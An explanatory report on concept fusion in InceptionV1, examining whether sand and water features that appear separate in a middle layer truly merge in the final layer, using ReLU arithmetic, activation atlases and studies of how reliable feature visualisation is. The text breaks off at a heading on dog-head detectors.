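# Concept fusion in deep networks: how separate early detectors such as sand and water merge into one later feature

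## How a convolutional network builds features, and what merging can mean

Concept fusion occurs when two concepts that are separate in an earlier layer of a neural network appear as one feature or activation in a later layer. The phrase is descriptive, as researchers have no agreed technical term for this. The sand and water example comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which reports that an image classifier represents the two separately in a middle layer, but that they look like one concept in the last layer before the output. Such observations are part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

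Several different computations can look like merging. A later unit might respond only when sand and water are both present, or it might respond to either. Two detectors may also be active in the same place without having merged. Telling these cases apart takes a little arithmetic and some idea of what a layer computes.

### InceptionV1

Many of the cases come from a single network. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and interpretability researchers usually call it InceptionV1. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the categories are animals and objects, including about a hundred breeds of dog, but a few, such as "sandbar" and "seashore", are closer to scenes. The network was trained on about 1.2 million images.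 An ensemble of seven versions of it won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, with the correct label missing from its top five guesses on 6.67% of the test images.

This model is small and old by current standards. Interpretability researchers kept using it partly because its neurons are easy to interpret; *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) calls them "unusually semantically meaningful". This is a reason for some caution, since a network chosen for its easily interpreted neurons may not be typical of networks in general.

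InceptionV1 has a few ordinary layers followed by nine larger blocks, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. The number marks the stage, and the letter marks the block's order within it. Between stages, the network shrinks its grid of positions by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The two blocks that matter most here are mixed4c, in the middle, and mixed5b, the last before the class scores.

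### What a layer computes

A convolutional layer consists of many detectors, or neurons, and each one repeats the same small calculation at every position of the layer below. It takes a window of the lower layer, say three positions by three, and multiplies every number in the window by a learned weight. It adds up the products, then adds one more learned number, the bias. If the total is negative the neuron outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the total. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

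output = ReLU(b + Σ w·a), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here a runs over all the inputs in the window, w is the weight on each, and b is the bias. Without the ReLU, a stack of convolutions would collapse into one large weighted sum, which can only add up evidence and cannot express a condition such as "only if both".

Each earlier neuron is therefore connected to each later one by a small map of weights, one for each place in the window. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read these maps directly. When the earlier neuron fires at a given place, it excites the later one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A hypothetical beach detector could have positive weights from a water neuron across the top of its window and from a sand neuron across the bottom. It would then respond to the arrangement of water above sand as well as to the presence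 of both.

Each block of InceptionV1 runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions side by side, together with a pooling branch, and joins the results. In mixed4c the four branches contribute 128, 256, 64 and 64 neurons, or 512 in all. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of inputs and has its own ReLU. When Olah and colleagues display a circuit, they multiply the two sets of weights together, and they acknowledge that this ignores one ReLU. This shortcut is usually harmless, but because of the ignored ReLU, a single block can compute more than the multiplied weights show.

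### Why later neurons cover more of the picture

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the image that can affect it. It grows with depth because each neuron takes input from a window of neurons in the previous layer, which have windows of their own. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row cover 5×5 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the general rule. The width of the receptive field is 1 plus, for each layer, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the width of the layer's window and the stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. A layer with stride 2 therefore doubles the contribution of every later layer.

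Applying this rule to the published dimensions of InceptionV1, following the widest branch of each block, gives receptive fields 299 pixels wide for mixed4c and 715 for mixed5b, both wider than the image. A neuron in the middle of the mixed4c grid can in principle respond to any pixel, so it would be wrong to explain fusion by saying that only late layers have access to the whole scene.

Pixels near the centre of a neuron's receptive field have more paths through which to influence it, as Araujo and colleagues point out. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases this influence follows a Gaussian curve, falling away quickly from the centre, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Growth in the effective field, rather than the theoretical one, is the more plausible reason why a mid-level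 neuron might respond to a patch of sand and a late one to a stretch of shoreline.

The grid also gets coarser. The output of mixed4c has 14×14 positions, one for every 16 pixels of the image in each direction, and mixed5b has 7×7, one for every 32. Each position in mixed5b covers the same area as four neighbouring positions in mixed4c, so sand and water that were side by side in mixed4c can end up at the same position in mixed5b even if no neuron has combined them.

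### Activation vectors, directions and features

At each position in a layer, every neuron has a value, and the list of these values is the activation vector for that position. One image yields 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each in mixed4c, and 49 vectors of 1,024 numbers each in mixed5b. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the neurons. It warns that an activation vector usually holds many concepts at once, which are hard to separate by looking only at positions.

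The natural way to break down such a vector is neuron by neuron, but it can also be broken down into directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is the simplest direction. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues for looking at both. Its main tool, also called feature visualisation, starts from random noise and adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction. When the target is the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron, the result is a black-and-white mosaic. The article also reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though at a lower rate than single neurons. This evidence was informal, and the examples of random directions were hand-picked.

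There are good mechanical reasons for both halves of that finding. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a special status and may encourage features to line up with them. But the next layer begins with a weighted sum, which can pick out any direction in a single step, whether or not that direction coincides with a neuron.

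"Feature" is the most slippery word in this area. Here it means a property of the input that a network represents, usually along one direction. Even the "one direction" part is an assumption. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) names it as a fundamental point of disagreement with the toy-model work. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing themselves to any:

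- A feature could be any function of the input. Then "sand plus water" is a feature by default, and the question of fusion becomes trivial. They resist this because cat and car seem to be features in a way that "cat+car" does not.
- A feature could be any property that people can understand. Beach would pass easily, but the definition excludes whatever a network has learned that people have no concept for.
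- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had this one in mind when writing, and admit that it is slightly circular.

The third makes it at least sensible to ask whether a bigger classifier would have a neuron for beaches, or only better neurons for sand and for water.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property they share.

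In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference is tolerable when most features are absent from most images.

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, since superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, according to which neuron superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. A neuron can fire for two things even when the layer has as many neurons as features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and sand produces the activations (2, 1) while water produces (1, 2). Both neurons fire for both things, but the next layer can recover sand exactly by taking two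 thirds of the first neuron minus one third of the second, which gives 1 for sand and 0 for water.

### Five readings of "merged"

Let s be 1 when sand is present and 0 when it is absent, and let w do the same for water. A later unit that takes both as input could compute their sum (s + w), their conjunction (1 only when both are 1) or their union (1 when at least one is 1). Two features can also look merged when they are only active at the same position, or when they are unrelated but share neurons. This report compares every case that follows with these five possibilities.

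| Unit | Neither | Sand alone | Water alone | Both | Both, minus the two single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: ReLU(s + w) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conjunction: ReLU(s + w − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Union: ReLU(s + w) − ReLU(s + w − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum and the conjunction have the same weights and differ only in the bias. The conjunction is a new composite feature in the full sense, because the unit outputs zero unless both sand and water are present. The sum only adds up evidence, so a value of 1 could come from either sand or water.

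The union is harder to build because no single ReLU neuron can compute it. To output 1 for sand alone, the sand weight and the bias must add up to 1, and likewise for water. To output 1 for both together, the two weights and the bias must also add up to 1. The only solution is a bias of 1 and two weights of zero, but that neuron outputs 1 whatever the input. A union needs two ReLU units and a further weighted sum that subtracts one from the other. The extra 1×1 step gives the 3×3 and 5×5 branches of an Inception block enough depth for this, and the next block can always do the subtraction. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They also report circuits that partly resemble an exclusive OR, in which the two inputs inhibit each other. A pure exclusive OR would output 1 for either input alone and 0 for both together.

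The last column of the table is useful for testing how a unit combines its inputs. It is zero if the unit just adds them, positive if the two together produce a larger response than the sum of their separate responses, and negative if the second input adds less than it would alone. Real units rarely give such clean values. With a bias of −0.5 instead of −1, the responses to sand, water and both are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which is partly a sum and partly a conjunction. Activations can also take values other than 0 and 1. With the bias at −1, sand at strength 2 and no water gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, the same response as sand and water each at strength 1. An experiment to show that a unit requires both inputs therefore has to control for the strength of each.

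Every entry in the column for both is positive, so all three units respond to a photograph of a beach, which contains sand and water. We can tell the units apart using pictures of sand without water and of water without sand, but not from strong responses to beaches.

There is some reason to expect InceptionV1 to compute real conjunctions by its final layers. After mixed5b, the network averages the 49 activation vectors into one and computes each logit, the raw score for a class, as a weighted sum with no ReLU. The "sandbar" logit can add sand evidence to water evidence, but it cannot make one conditional on the other. If the classifier needs a strict AND, some layer up to and including mixed5b has to compute it. It may not need one, because classes compete and a simple sum may be enough to put "sandbar" ahead.

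A layer can also appear to have merged two features when it has not. Suppose the later layer still has one neuron for sand and another for water. Sand gives the activations (1, 0), water gives (0, 1), and a position that covers both gives (1, 1). Elhage and colleagues treat this as the ordinary case, in which the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all active features. The two features have not fused, and a neuron in the next layer can still detect sand alone by giving the water neuron zero weight. But a feature visualisation of the vector (1, 1) would probably show a scene containing both, just as the black-and-white mosaic did. Measuring the layer along the combined direction, by adding the two activations, also gives 1, 1 and 2, the same values as a single feature that sums sand and water. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether the layer still has separate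 sand and water directions.

The other thing that can look like merging is sharing, where several features use the same neurons. Suppose a third feature, typewriters, uses the same two neurons and produces (1, 1). Each neuron is now polysemantic, the layer holds three features in two dimensions, and a beach gives the same activations as a typewriter. Elhage and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity as the result of too many features being active at once. It does little harm if the first two features seldom occur together, which is a much safer assumption for cats and cars than for sand and water.

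A neuron's responses alone don't show whether it detects a union of related cases or is shared by unrelated features. A neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts can respond with 1 to each, as can a neuron that fires for dogs facing left and dogs facing right. Olah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the inputs are related, which is a human and sometimes debatable judgement. A better test is how later layers use the signal. They can treat the cases of a union alike, but when unrelated features share a neuron, they need input from other neurons to distinguish those features.

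## Sand and water in InceptionV1

The claim that sand and water merge comes from comparing two activation atlases of InceptionV1, one for layer mixed4c and one for mixed5b. An activation atlas is a picture of a layer's activations, introduced by Shan Carter and four colleagues in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Earlier visualisations mostly covered a single neuron or a single photograph, but Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of a whole layer that also showed which neurons tend to fire together. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, because a reader learns more about what English can express from its common words than from its 26 letters.

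### How to build an activation atlas

The construction has five steps.

1. Run one million photographs through the network, picked at random from the ImageNet training set.
2. From each photograph, keep the activation vector at one random position in the chosen layer, avoiding the edges. For mixed4c this yields a million vectors of 512 numbers each. (Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 was often enough.)
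3. Give each vector a point on a flat map, using an algorithm called UMAP that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
4. Lay a grid over the map and average all the vectors in each cell.
5. Use feature visualisation to make an image, or icon, for each average, and put it in its cell.

Each icon is therefore a synthetic image made to match an average of activations from many photographs.

The last step uses an unusual objective. To visualise a direction v, researchers normally search for an image whose activation vector h has the largest possible dot product with v. Carter and colleagues multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

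score = (h·v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Multiplying the dot product by a power of cosine similarity matters for sand and water. Suppose a layer has one sand neuron and one water neuron, written in that order, and the target is v = (1, 1). An image filled with strong sand texture produces (10, 0), and an image of a shoreline produces (4, 4). On the dot product alone, the sand image scores 10 and the shoreline scores 8. But the sand image's cosine similarity with the target is only 0.71. With n = 4, the power Gilboa and Gur-Ari used in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) when they applied the method to other networks, the sand image's score drops to 2.5 while the shoreline's stays at 8. So when an average vector contains both sand and water, the objective favours an image that contains both.

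Carter and colleagues also whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They report that this improves the images, but they don't fully understand why.

Each cell also gets a label, the class that it most supports. This label comes from attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector raises or lowers the logit of a class c:

attribution to c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

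The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by how fast the logit would rise if that neuron fired slightly more, then adds up the products. The atlas averages this over all the vectors in a cell. In mixed5b the calculation is simple because the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. In mixed4c several more layers lie between the activations and the logit, so the formula becomes a linear approximation whose value depends on what else is in the photograph. Carter and colleagues warn that the labels in some areas of a layer this early can be "somewhat chaotic".

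### What Carter and colleagues saw

In one region of the mixed4c atlas, the icons change from animal feet to bare ground and floors, with attributions to "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". Below these, sandy and rocky backgrounds gradually become beaches and open water. The water icons support "seashore", but also "starfish", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus", although they show no animals. Lakes and oceans are not clearly distinct in this layer.

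In this region, Carter and colleagues identify sand and water as separate concepts, both with strong attributions to "sandbar". They compare these with a detail from the mixed5b atlas, where the two "seem to be fused into one activation", and interpret this as an example of new concepts appearing from combinations of old ones. Google's announcement, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, is slightly more cautious, saying only that the new concepts "seem to be appearing". The evidence in both texts consists of the icons and their attributions, without measurements of which neurons are involved or how they respond to sand alone.

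Carter and colleagues also trace a path across the mixed4c atlas from water to beach to rocky cliffs, which weakens the contrast between the two layers. If the middle layer already has beach icons between water and rock, the difference between the layers may be one of degree, or may depend on which cells one compares. Carter and colleagues add, however, that such paths are drawn after the fact on a flat map, and that nobody knows how they run through the original 512 dimensions.

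The strong attributions to "sandbar" also don't settle much about whether the network needs sand and water together or just adds them. Suppose the logit is s + w, where s and w are the strengths of sand and water in a beach photograph, both equal to 1. The gradient is 1 for each, so each gets an attribution of 1. Now suppose the logit is ReLU(s + w − 1), which needs both. The gradients and attributions are again 1. The two networks would differ on a photograph of sand without water, but the atlas averages over photographs with and without water.

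Two other examples from the same article help show what, if anything, is special about sand and water. The first is "cabbage", which Carter and colleagues follow through three layers. In mixed3b the relevant icons are very unspecific. By mixed4c they resemble leaves that could belong to any plant, and by mixed5b the leaves curve into balls. This looks like refinement, since a broad concept narrows and there is no second concept for it to merge with.

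The distinction between refinement and combination is less clear than it looks, though. A cabbage detector could combine leaf texture with a round outline, much as a beach detector could combine sand with water. Observers are more likely to notice the combination in the beach detector because "sand" and "water", unlike "round outline", are familiar nouns.

The "fireboat" example is closer to sand and water. In mixed5b, the activations that support this class correspond closely to it. In mixed4d, three blocks earlier, they fall into separate clusters that show windows, cranes and water, which Carter and colleagues summarise as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'". The windows cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network uses the same mid-level activations for several classes. Water backgrounds help it distinguish fireboats from streetcars.

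The plus signs in that summary may be literally correct. Streetcars seldom have water behind them, so adding up the evidence could be enough to put "fireboat" ahead. Carter and colleagues acknowledge they cherry-picked the icons for this comparison.

Concepts also split in deeper layers. The atlas has a vague "mammalian" area in mixed4a. By mixed4b, animals and people are separate, and later blocks divide them further.

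### A beach without a beach neuron

The layer with one sand neuron and one water neuron can produce the whole observation without any new feature. In a vertical strip of six positions running from open water at the top to dry sand at the bottom, the top three positions give (0, 1) and the bottom three give (1, 0). Max-pooling the strip in pairs keeps the larger value of each neuron. The top pair then gives (0, 1) and the bottom pair gives (1, 0), but the middle pair straddles the waterline and gives (1, 1).

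An atlas of the lower layer would have a sand cell and a water cell. An atlas of the pooled layer would also have a third cell, for vectors near (1, 1), with an icon showing a beach, even though neither layer has a beach neuron and no weight has combined sand with water. InceptionV1 has this kind of pooling step between mixed4e and mixed5a.

Larger receptive fields have the same effect without pooling, because a late sand neuron and a late water neuron that each respond to a wide area will often fire at the same position. Carter and colleagues mention the larger receptive fields of later layers as a reason why late icons show more of an object. They don't discuss them as an alternative explanation of the sandbar case.

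Attribution makes the combined cell easy to find. Suppose the "sandbar" logit gives each neuron a weight of 1. The sand cell and the water cell then each have an attribution of 1, and the (1, 1) cell has an attribution of 2. A search of mixed5b for the cells that most favour "sandbar" will find the beach icon first, even though the pure sand and pure water cells are still there. Carter and colleagues give no rule for choosing the cells in this comparison, so it is hard to say how much such a search contributed.

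Averaging can also produce a beach from separate parts. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are pure sand, (1, 0), and half are pure water, (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). Halving v halves the score of every candidate image and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the search ends at the same image. The icon shows a beach even though no vector in the cell came from one.

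UMAP ought to keep pure sand and pure water apart, so this extreme case is unlikely in a well-made atlas. Milder versions are more plausible where sand shades into water, especially with a coarse grid. The remedy is to look at the vectors before averaging them. *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring the same kind of activations, groups activation vectors from 300,000 images into clusters and displays, for each cluster, up to 15 icons made from individual vectors as well as one made from the average. If every individual icon in the sandbar cell showed both sand and water, averaging could not be the explanation, but co-activation still could.

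Mixed5b also sits directly below the class scores, and "sandbar" is one of the classes, so the fused icon may result from training on that label rather than from a general tendency of deep layers to combine materials into scenes. The blocks between mixed4c and mixed5b would be the natural place to check. Carter and colleagues made atlases for many layers, but they describe the sand and water comparison only for these two.

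### The limits Carter and colleagues list

Carter and colleagues write that activation atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure". An activation vector is a mixture of many neurons, and the atlas replaces it with one icon. This limit matters for sand and water because a reader cannot tell from the icon whether it represents one feature or several active together. Carter and colleagues considered ways to recover some of this structure, such as matrix factorisation, but did not have a working method.

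They also report that the layers' maps are not aligned, so similar features turn up in unrelated places. Nothing in the two atlases therefore connects the mixed5b beach cell to the sand and water cells of mixed4c. People infer the link because the pictures look related. A direct test would need to follow the same photographs through both layers or read the weights between them.

The map depends on the choice of layout algorithm and grid size. UMAP and a similar algorithm, t-SNE, are both reasonable and could give different layouts. Carter and colleagues compare the grid size to the bin size of a histogram, and warn that a bad choice can hide important features in the averages. They also tried ordinary clustering instead of a grid, but rejected it because the images looked worse and were harder to interpret. This is a fair reason for a browsing tool, but it means they chose the procedure partly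 because it produces clear pictures, and a picture's clarity is not evidence that it corresponds to a single feature.

An atlas covers only the activations in its sample. A million training photographs presumably include far more beaches than pictures of sand against water in a laboratory tank. Rare combinations like this would be the most useful for separating sand from water, but they barely affect the averages.

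Gilboa and Gur-Ari give another reason not to treat an atlas cell as a neuron. They trained narrow and wide networks on the same tasks and compared atlases of the last hidden layer with visualisations of its individual neurons. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 20 neurons in that layer and one with 2,048 both reached 99.0% accuracy. The wide network's atlas had the clearer structure, such as separate groups for open and closed forms of the digit 4, but people could not interpret the visualisations of its individual neurons. The network seemed to spread its information over all the neurons. A coherent icon can therefore come from a layer in which no single neuron represents what the icon depicts.

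As a control, they also built atlases from the raw digit images instead of activations. The icons were less interpretable, which suggests that an atlas's structure comes at least partly from what the network learned and not just from averaging and optimisation.

### How far to trust the pictures

All of this assumes that an icon is a good guide to the activation behind it. Researchers have tested this assumption for feature visualisation in general, often on InceptionV1, with mixed results.

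The most direct tests measure whether the images help people predict what a network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for one of InceptionV1's neurons and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with real photographs that strongly activated the neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with the real photographs.

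People are less accurate when they see only one reference image, as they do for each cell of an atlas. Borowski and colleagues report 65% accuracy with a single synthetic image and 73% with a single photograph. The task was also easy, since one of the two photographs always came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom. Telling a sand-and-water neuron from a water neuron would be much harder, because both respond strongly to beaches.

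Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had participants predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's activation. Someone would need to know this to tell whether a neuron requires the sand, the water or both. Feature visualisations raised accuracy from 60% with no reference images to 68%, but had no substantial advantage over simpler aids such as photographs that strongly activate the neuron.

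Nobody seems to have run such a test on the sandbar icon. The closest study for atlases is a medical one, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026). Gustav, Wolf and colleagues made atlases for a vision transformer (a different type of network from InceptionV1) that classifies microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists labelled the icons independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for a coarse grouping of cancers, 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue, and 0.11 for eleven fine-grained cancer types.

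Gustav and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real similarities between the cancers, because the pathologists also disagreed more about real images of those types. These similarities probably explain most of the disagreement. But on the nine tissue types agreement was 0.75 for real images, so the icons seem to lower agreement as well. Sand and water are easier to tell apart, and most people would probably agree that the fused icon contains both. That agreement wouldn't show how the network computes the fused feature, and Gustav and colleagues describe such images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

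Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make the sharpest criticism of feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that one can build a network whose feature visualisations are wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation. The circuit passes on the signal of, say, a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images, so the resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs but its visualisation shows a donut. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7% when they added circuits like this to every unit of the last layer.

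Nobody tampered with the network that Carter and colleagues studied, so this trick matters mainly as proof that visualisations can misrepresent a network's normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in the ordinary InceptionV1. They made visualisations for its class units and fed them through the network. In each layer, they measured how similar the resulting activations were to those from photographs of the same class, using the similarity between photographs of different classes as a baseline. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations from cat photographs, for example, were about as dissimilar to those from a cat visualisation as to those from aeroplane photographs. The similarity between photographs and visualisations rose only in the last third.

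This is a problem for any account of how an icon's content built up through the network. Mixed4c is about halfway through, in the range where the similarity was low. An optimised image could produce the right activations in mixed5b through mixed4c activations that no real beach would cause. The sand and water visible in the image would then be weak evidence of which mid-level neurons a real beach excites.

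The result doesn't fully transfer to atlases. Geirhos and colleagues visualised class units by maximising their activation, whereas an atlas icon is optimised towards a target produced by real photographs, and the cosine factor penalises images that match only part of that target. This should keep the icon closer to natural activity in the layer being visualised, though it doesn't constrain the layers below. One could check this by passing each icon back through the network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a single-feature variant of the atlas that includes this step and colours each icon's border by how strongly the icon actually activates the feature.

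An ideal feature visualisation finds the input that makes a unit respond most, and sometimes also the one that makes it respond least. Geirhos and colleagues prove that these extremes don't allow reliable predictions about other inputs, even under strong assumptions about the unit. For example, with s and w between 0 and 1, one unit could compute half the sum of sand and water, (s + w)/2, and another their conjunction, ReLU(s + w − 1). Both give their maximum, 1, when sand and water are fully present, and 0 when both are absent, so someone who saw only those two images and values could not tell the units apart. But for sand alone, half the sum gives 0.5 and the conjunction gives 0.

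They advise using feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation, and combining it with other methods, including real photographs. By that standard, the sandbar comparison is a good use of the method as long as it remains a hypothesis.

Other researchers have tried to improve the images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) argues that feature visualisation had relied on tricks to make its images interpretable. Its method, MACO, fixes how much of each spatial frequency an image contains and optimises only where the patterns fall, which keeps the result closer to natural images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) showed a ResNet50 classifier images made to represent its own classes. It correctly identified 21% of the standard images, 29% of those from MACO and 99.9% of those from their own method, which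 matches the statistics of activations from real photographs.

That makes the images much more recognisable, but it brings back an old problem for sand and water. Photographs that excite a water neuron often contain sand, so an image that matches their statistics may contain sand too. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing grass that appears in the visualisation of a bird's beak, and reduce it by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron. They also concede that every method they tried, including their own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, and water next to sand may well be one.

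Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single image that most strongly activates a feature with a sample of many plausible ones. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)), where p(x) is the probability of a natural image x, s(x) is how strongly x activates the feature, and β sets how strongly the sample favours activating images. They tested the method on a newer vision network, DINOv3.

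The sample would reveal a unit that computes a union, because sand alone, water alone and both together activate such a unit equally and would therefore appear in their natural proportions. A sum and a conjunction are harder to tell apart, because both give a picture with sand and water the same factor, exp(β), over a picture with only sand. Separating them would require comparing pictures of sand alone with pictures of neither sand nor water, since a sum gives more weight to sand alone, while a conjunction weights the two equally.

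### What the observation leaves open

The two atlases are consistent with all five readings of "merged", but some are more likely than others. Co-activation, in which mixed5b still has separate sand and water features that fire at the same position, needs the fewest assumptions, because pooling and wider receptive fields would produce it anyway. A sum fits just as well, since the classifier needs to add up evidence for "sandbar". Carter and colleagues' phrase "new concepts" most naturally suggests a conjunction, which would also produce the fused icon, but they report no evidence that any neuron in mixed5b stops firing when the sand or the water is missing.

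A union is a less natural explanation, because a unit that treats sand and water as interchangeable would be of limited use for recognising sandbars. It is still possible, particularly if the cell averages over patches of sand and patches of water. The weakest explanation is that unrelated features share neurons. Sand and water occur together and support the same class, so there is little reason to think they ended up in one icon by accident.

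Learning more requires examining the individual neurons behind the icon. One could record how the neurons that contribute most to the mixed5b cell's average vector respond to desert dunes, open sea and shorelines.

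## Parts and views: the car detector and the dog-head detector

The evidence for a merger of sand and water comes from pictures of activations. For two other mergers in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues read the weights that connect the earlier neurons to the later one. One merger produces a neuron that combines car windows with wheels, and the other produces a neuron that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The car neuron is in mixed4c, where sand and water still look separate, so the network is already building composite detectors at that depth.

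### Reading the weights between two neurons

Each pair of connected neurons has a small grid of weights between them, 25 in a 5×5 convolution. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative ones inhibit it. The curve detectors in mixed3b, for example, respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels and take most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors. When a cruder detector has the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights between them lie along the arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative values. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. If the cruder detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

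A grid like this means little without knowing what both neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses feature visualisations as labels, much as a programmer reverse-engineering software names the variables. A misleading visualisation would mislabel the weights without changing their values. There are also far too many connections to inspect, so Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights, and they admit that they don't know how much the many small ones matter.

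Weights are especially useful for studying inhibition because a negative weight is visible even when the neuron's output is zero. After the ReLU, a neuron outputs zero whether nothing excites it or something strongly inhibits it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* gives this asymmetry as the reason standard interpretability tools handle inhibition badly.

### Windows above wheels

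The car neuron responds to windows at the top of its convolutional kernel and wheels at the bottom. Voss and colleagues confirm this with a second kind of picture. At each position in the kernel, they treat the weights from all the input neurons as a direction and make a feature visualisation of it. The upper positions show window-like features and the lower ones wheel-like features. They warn that this method fails when one position responds to several very different things.

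As with sand and water, whether the car detector is a strict conjunction or a weighted sum with a threshold depends on the bias, which sets the threshold. The table below gives the responses of three hypothetical neurons. The first two have a weight of +1 for windows at the top and +1 for wheels at the bottom, and differ only in their bias. The third also has a weight of −1 for each part in the wrong place, to show the separate effect of arrangement.

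| Picture | Bias 0 | Bias −1 | Bias −1, with negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows at the top, no wheels | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels at the bottom, no windows | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels above windows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows and wheels everywhere | 2 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three neurons responds to an upside-down car, not even the one that only sums its inputs. So a neuron can depend on arrangement without requiring both parts. The last row shows that without negative weights, a jumble of windows and wheels activates the neuron as much as a proper car does, because each part appears in the right place as well as in the wrong one.

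The published evidence supports the view that the car neuron depends on how the parts are arranged, but it doesn't establish the neuron's threshold. Olah and colleagues write that InceptionV1 contains circuits for AND, OR and XOR (exclusive OR), but they don't say which of these describes the car neuron. Neither article gives the neuron's bias or its response to windows without wheels. A graded sum seems more likely than a strict conjunction, since tall grass or another car often hides the wheels and a useful detector should tolerate that. Measuring the neuron's response to photographs of cars with the wheels painted out would test this.

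The inputs may also respond to more than their names suggest. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) compared the filters of older classifiers, mainly versions of AlexNet, with the labelled parts of objects. Some combinations of filters detected wheels well, because wheels help to identify vehicles, but the filters also fired on other things. Headlights, eyes and tails were detected less well. InceptionV1 is a different network, but its "wheel" neuron could easily fire on other things too, and the car neuron would then combine windows with wheels and whatever else activates the "wheel" neuron.

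In the next layer, the network has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

The hypothetical beach detector, with water above sand, would have the same design as the car neuron. Voss and colleagues report that in networks that average over all positions at the end, as InceptionV1 does, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands. Their examples come from the 5×5 branch of mixed5b, the layer in which sand and water seem to fuse. Banded weights vary with height but hardly from left to right, so a neuron with them could distinguish water above sand from sand above water, but not water on the left from water on the right. This would suit shorelines, but the bands appear throughout the layer, so they are not evidence that a beach detector exists.

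### Dog heads facing left and right

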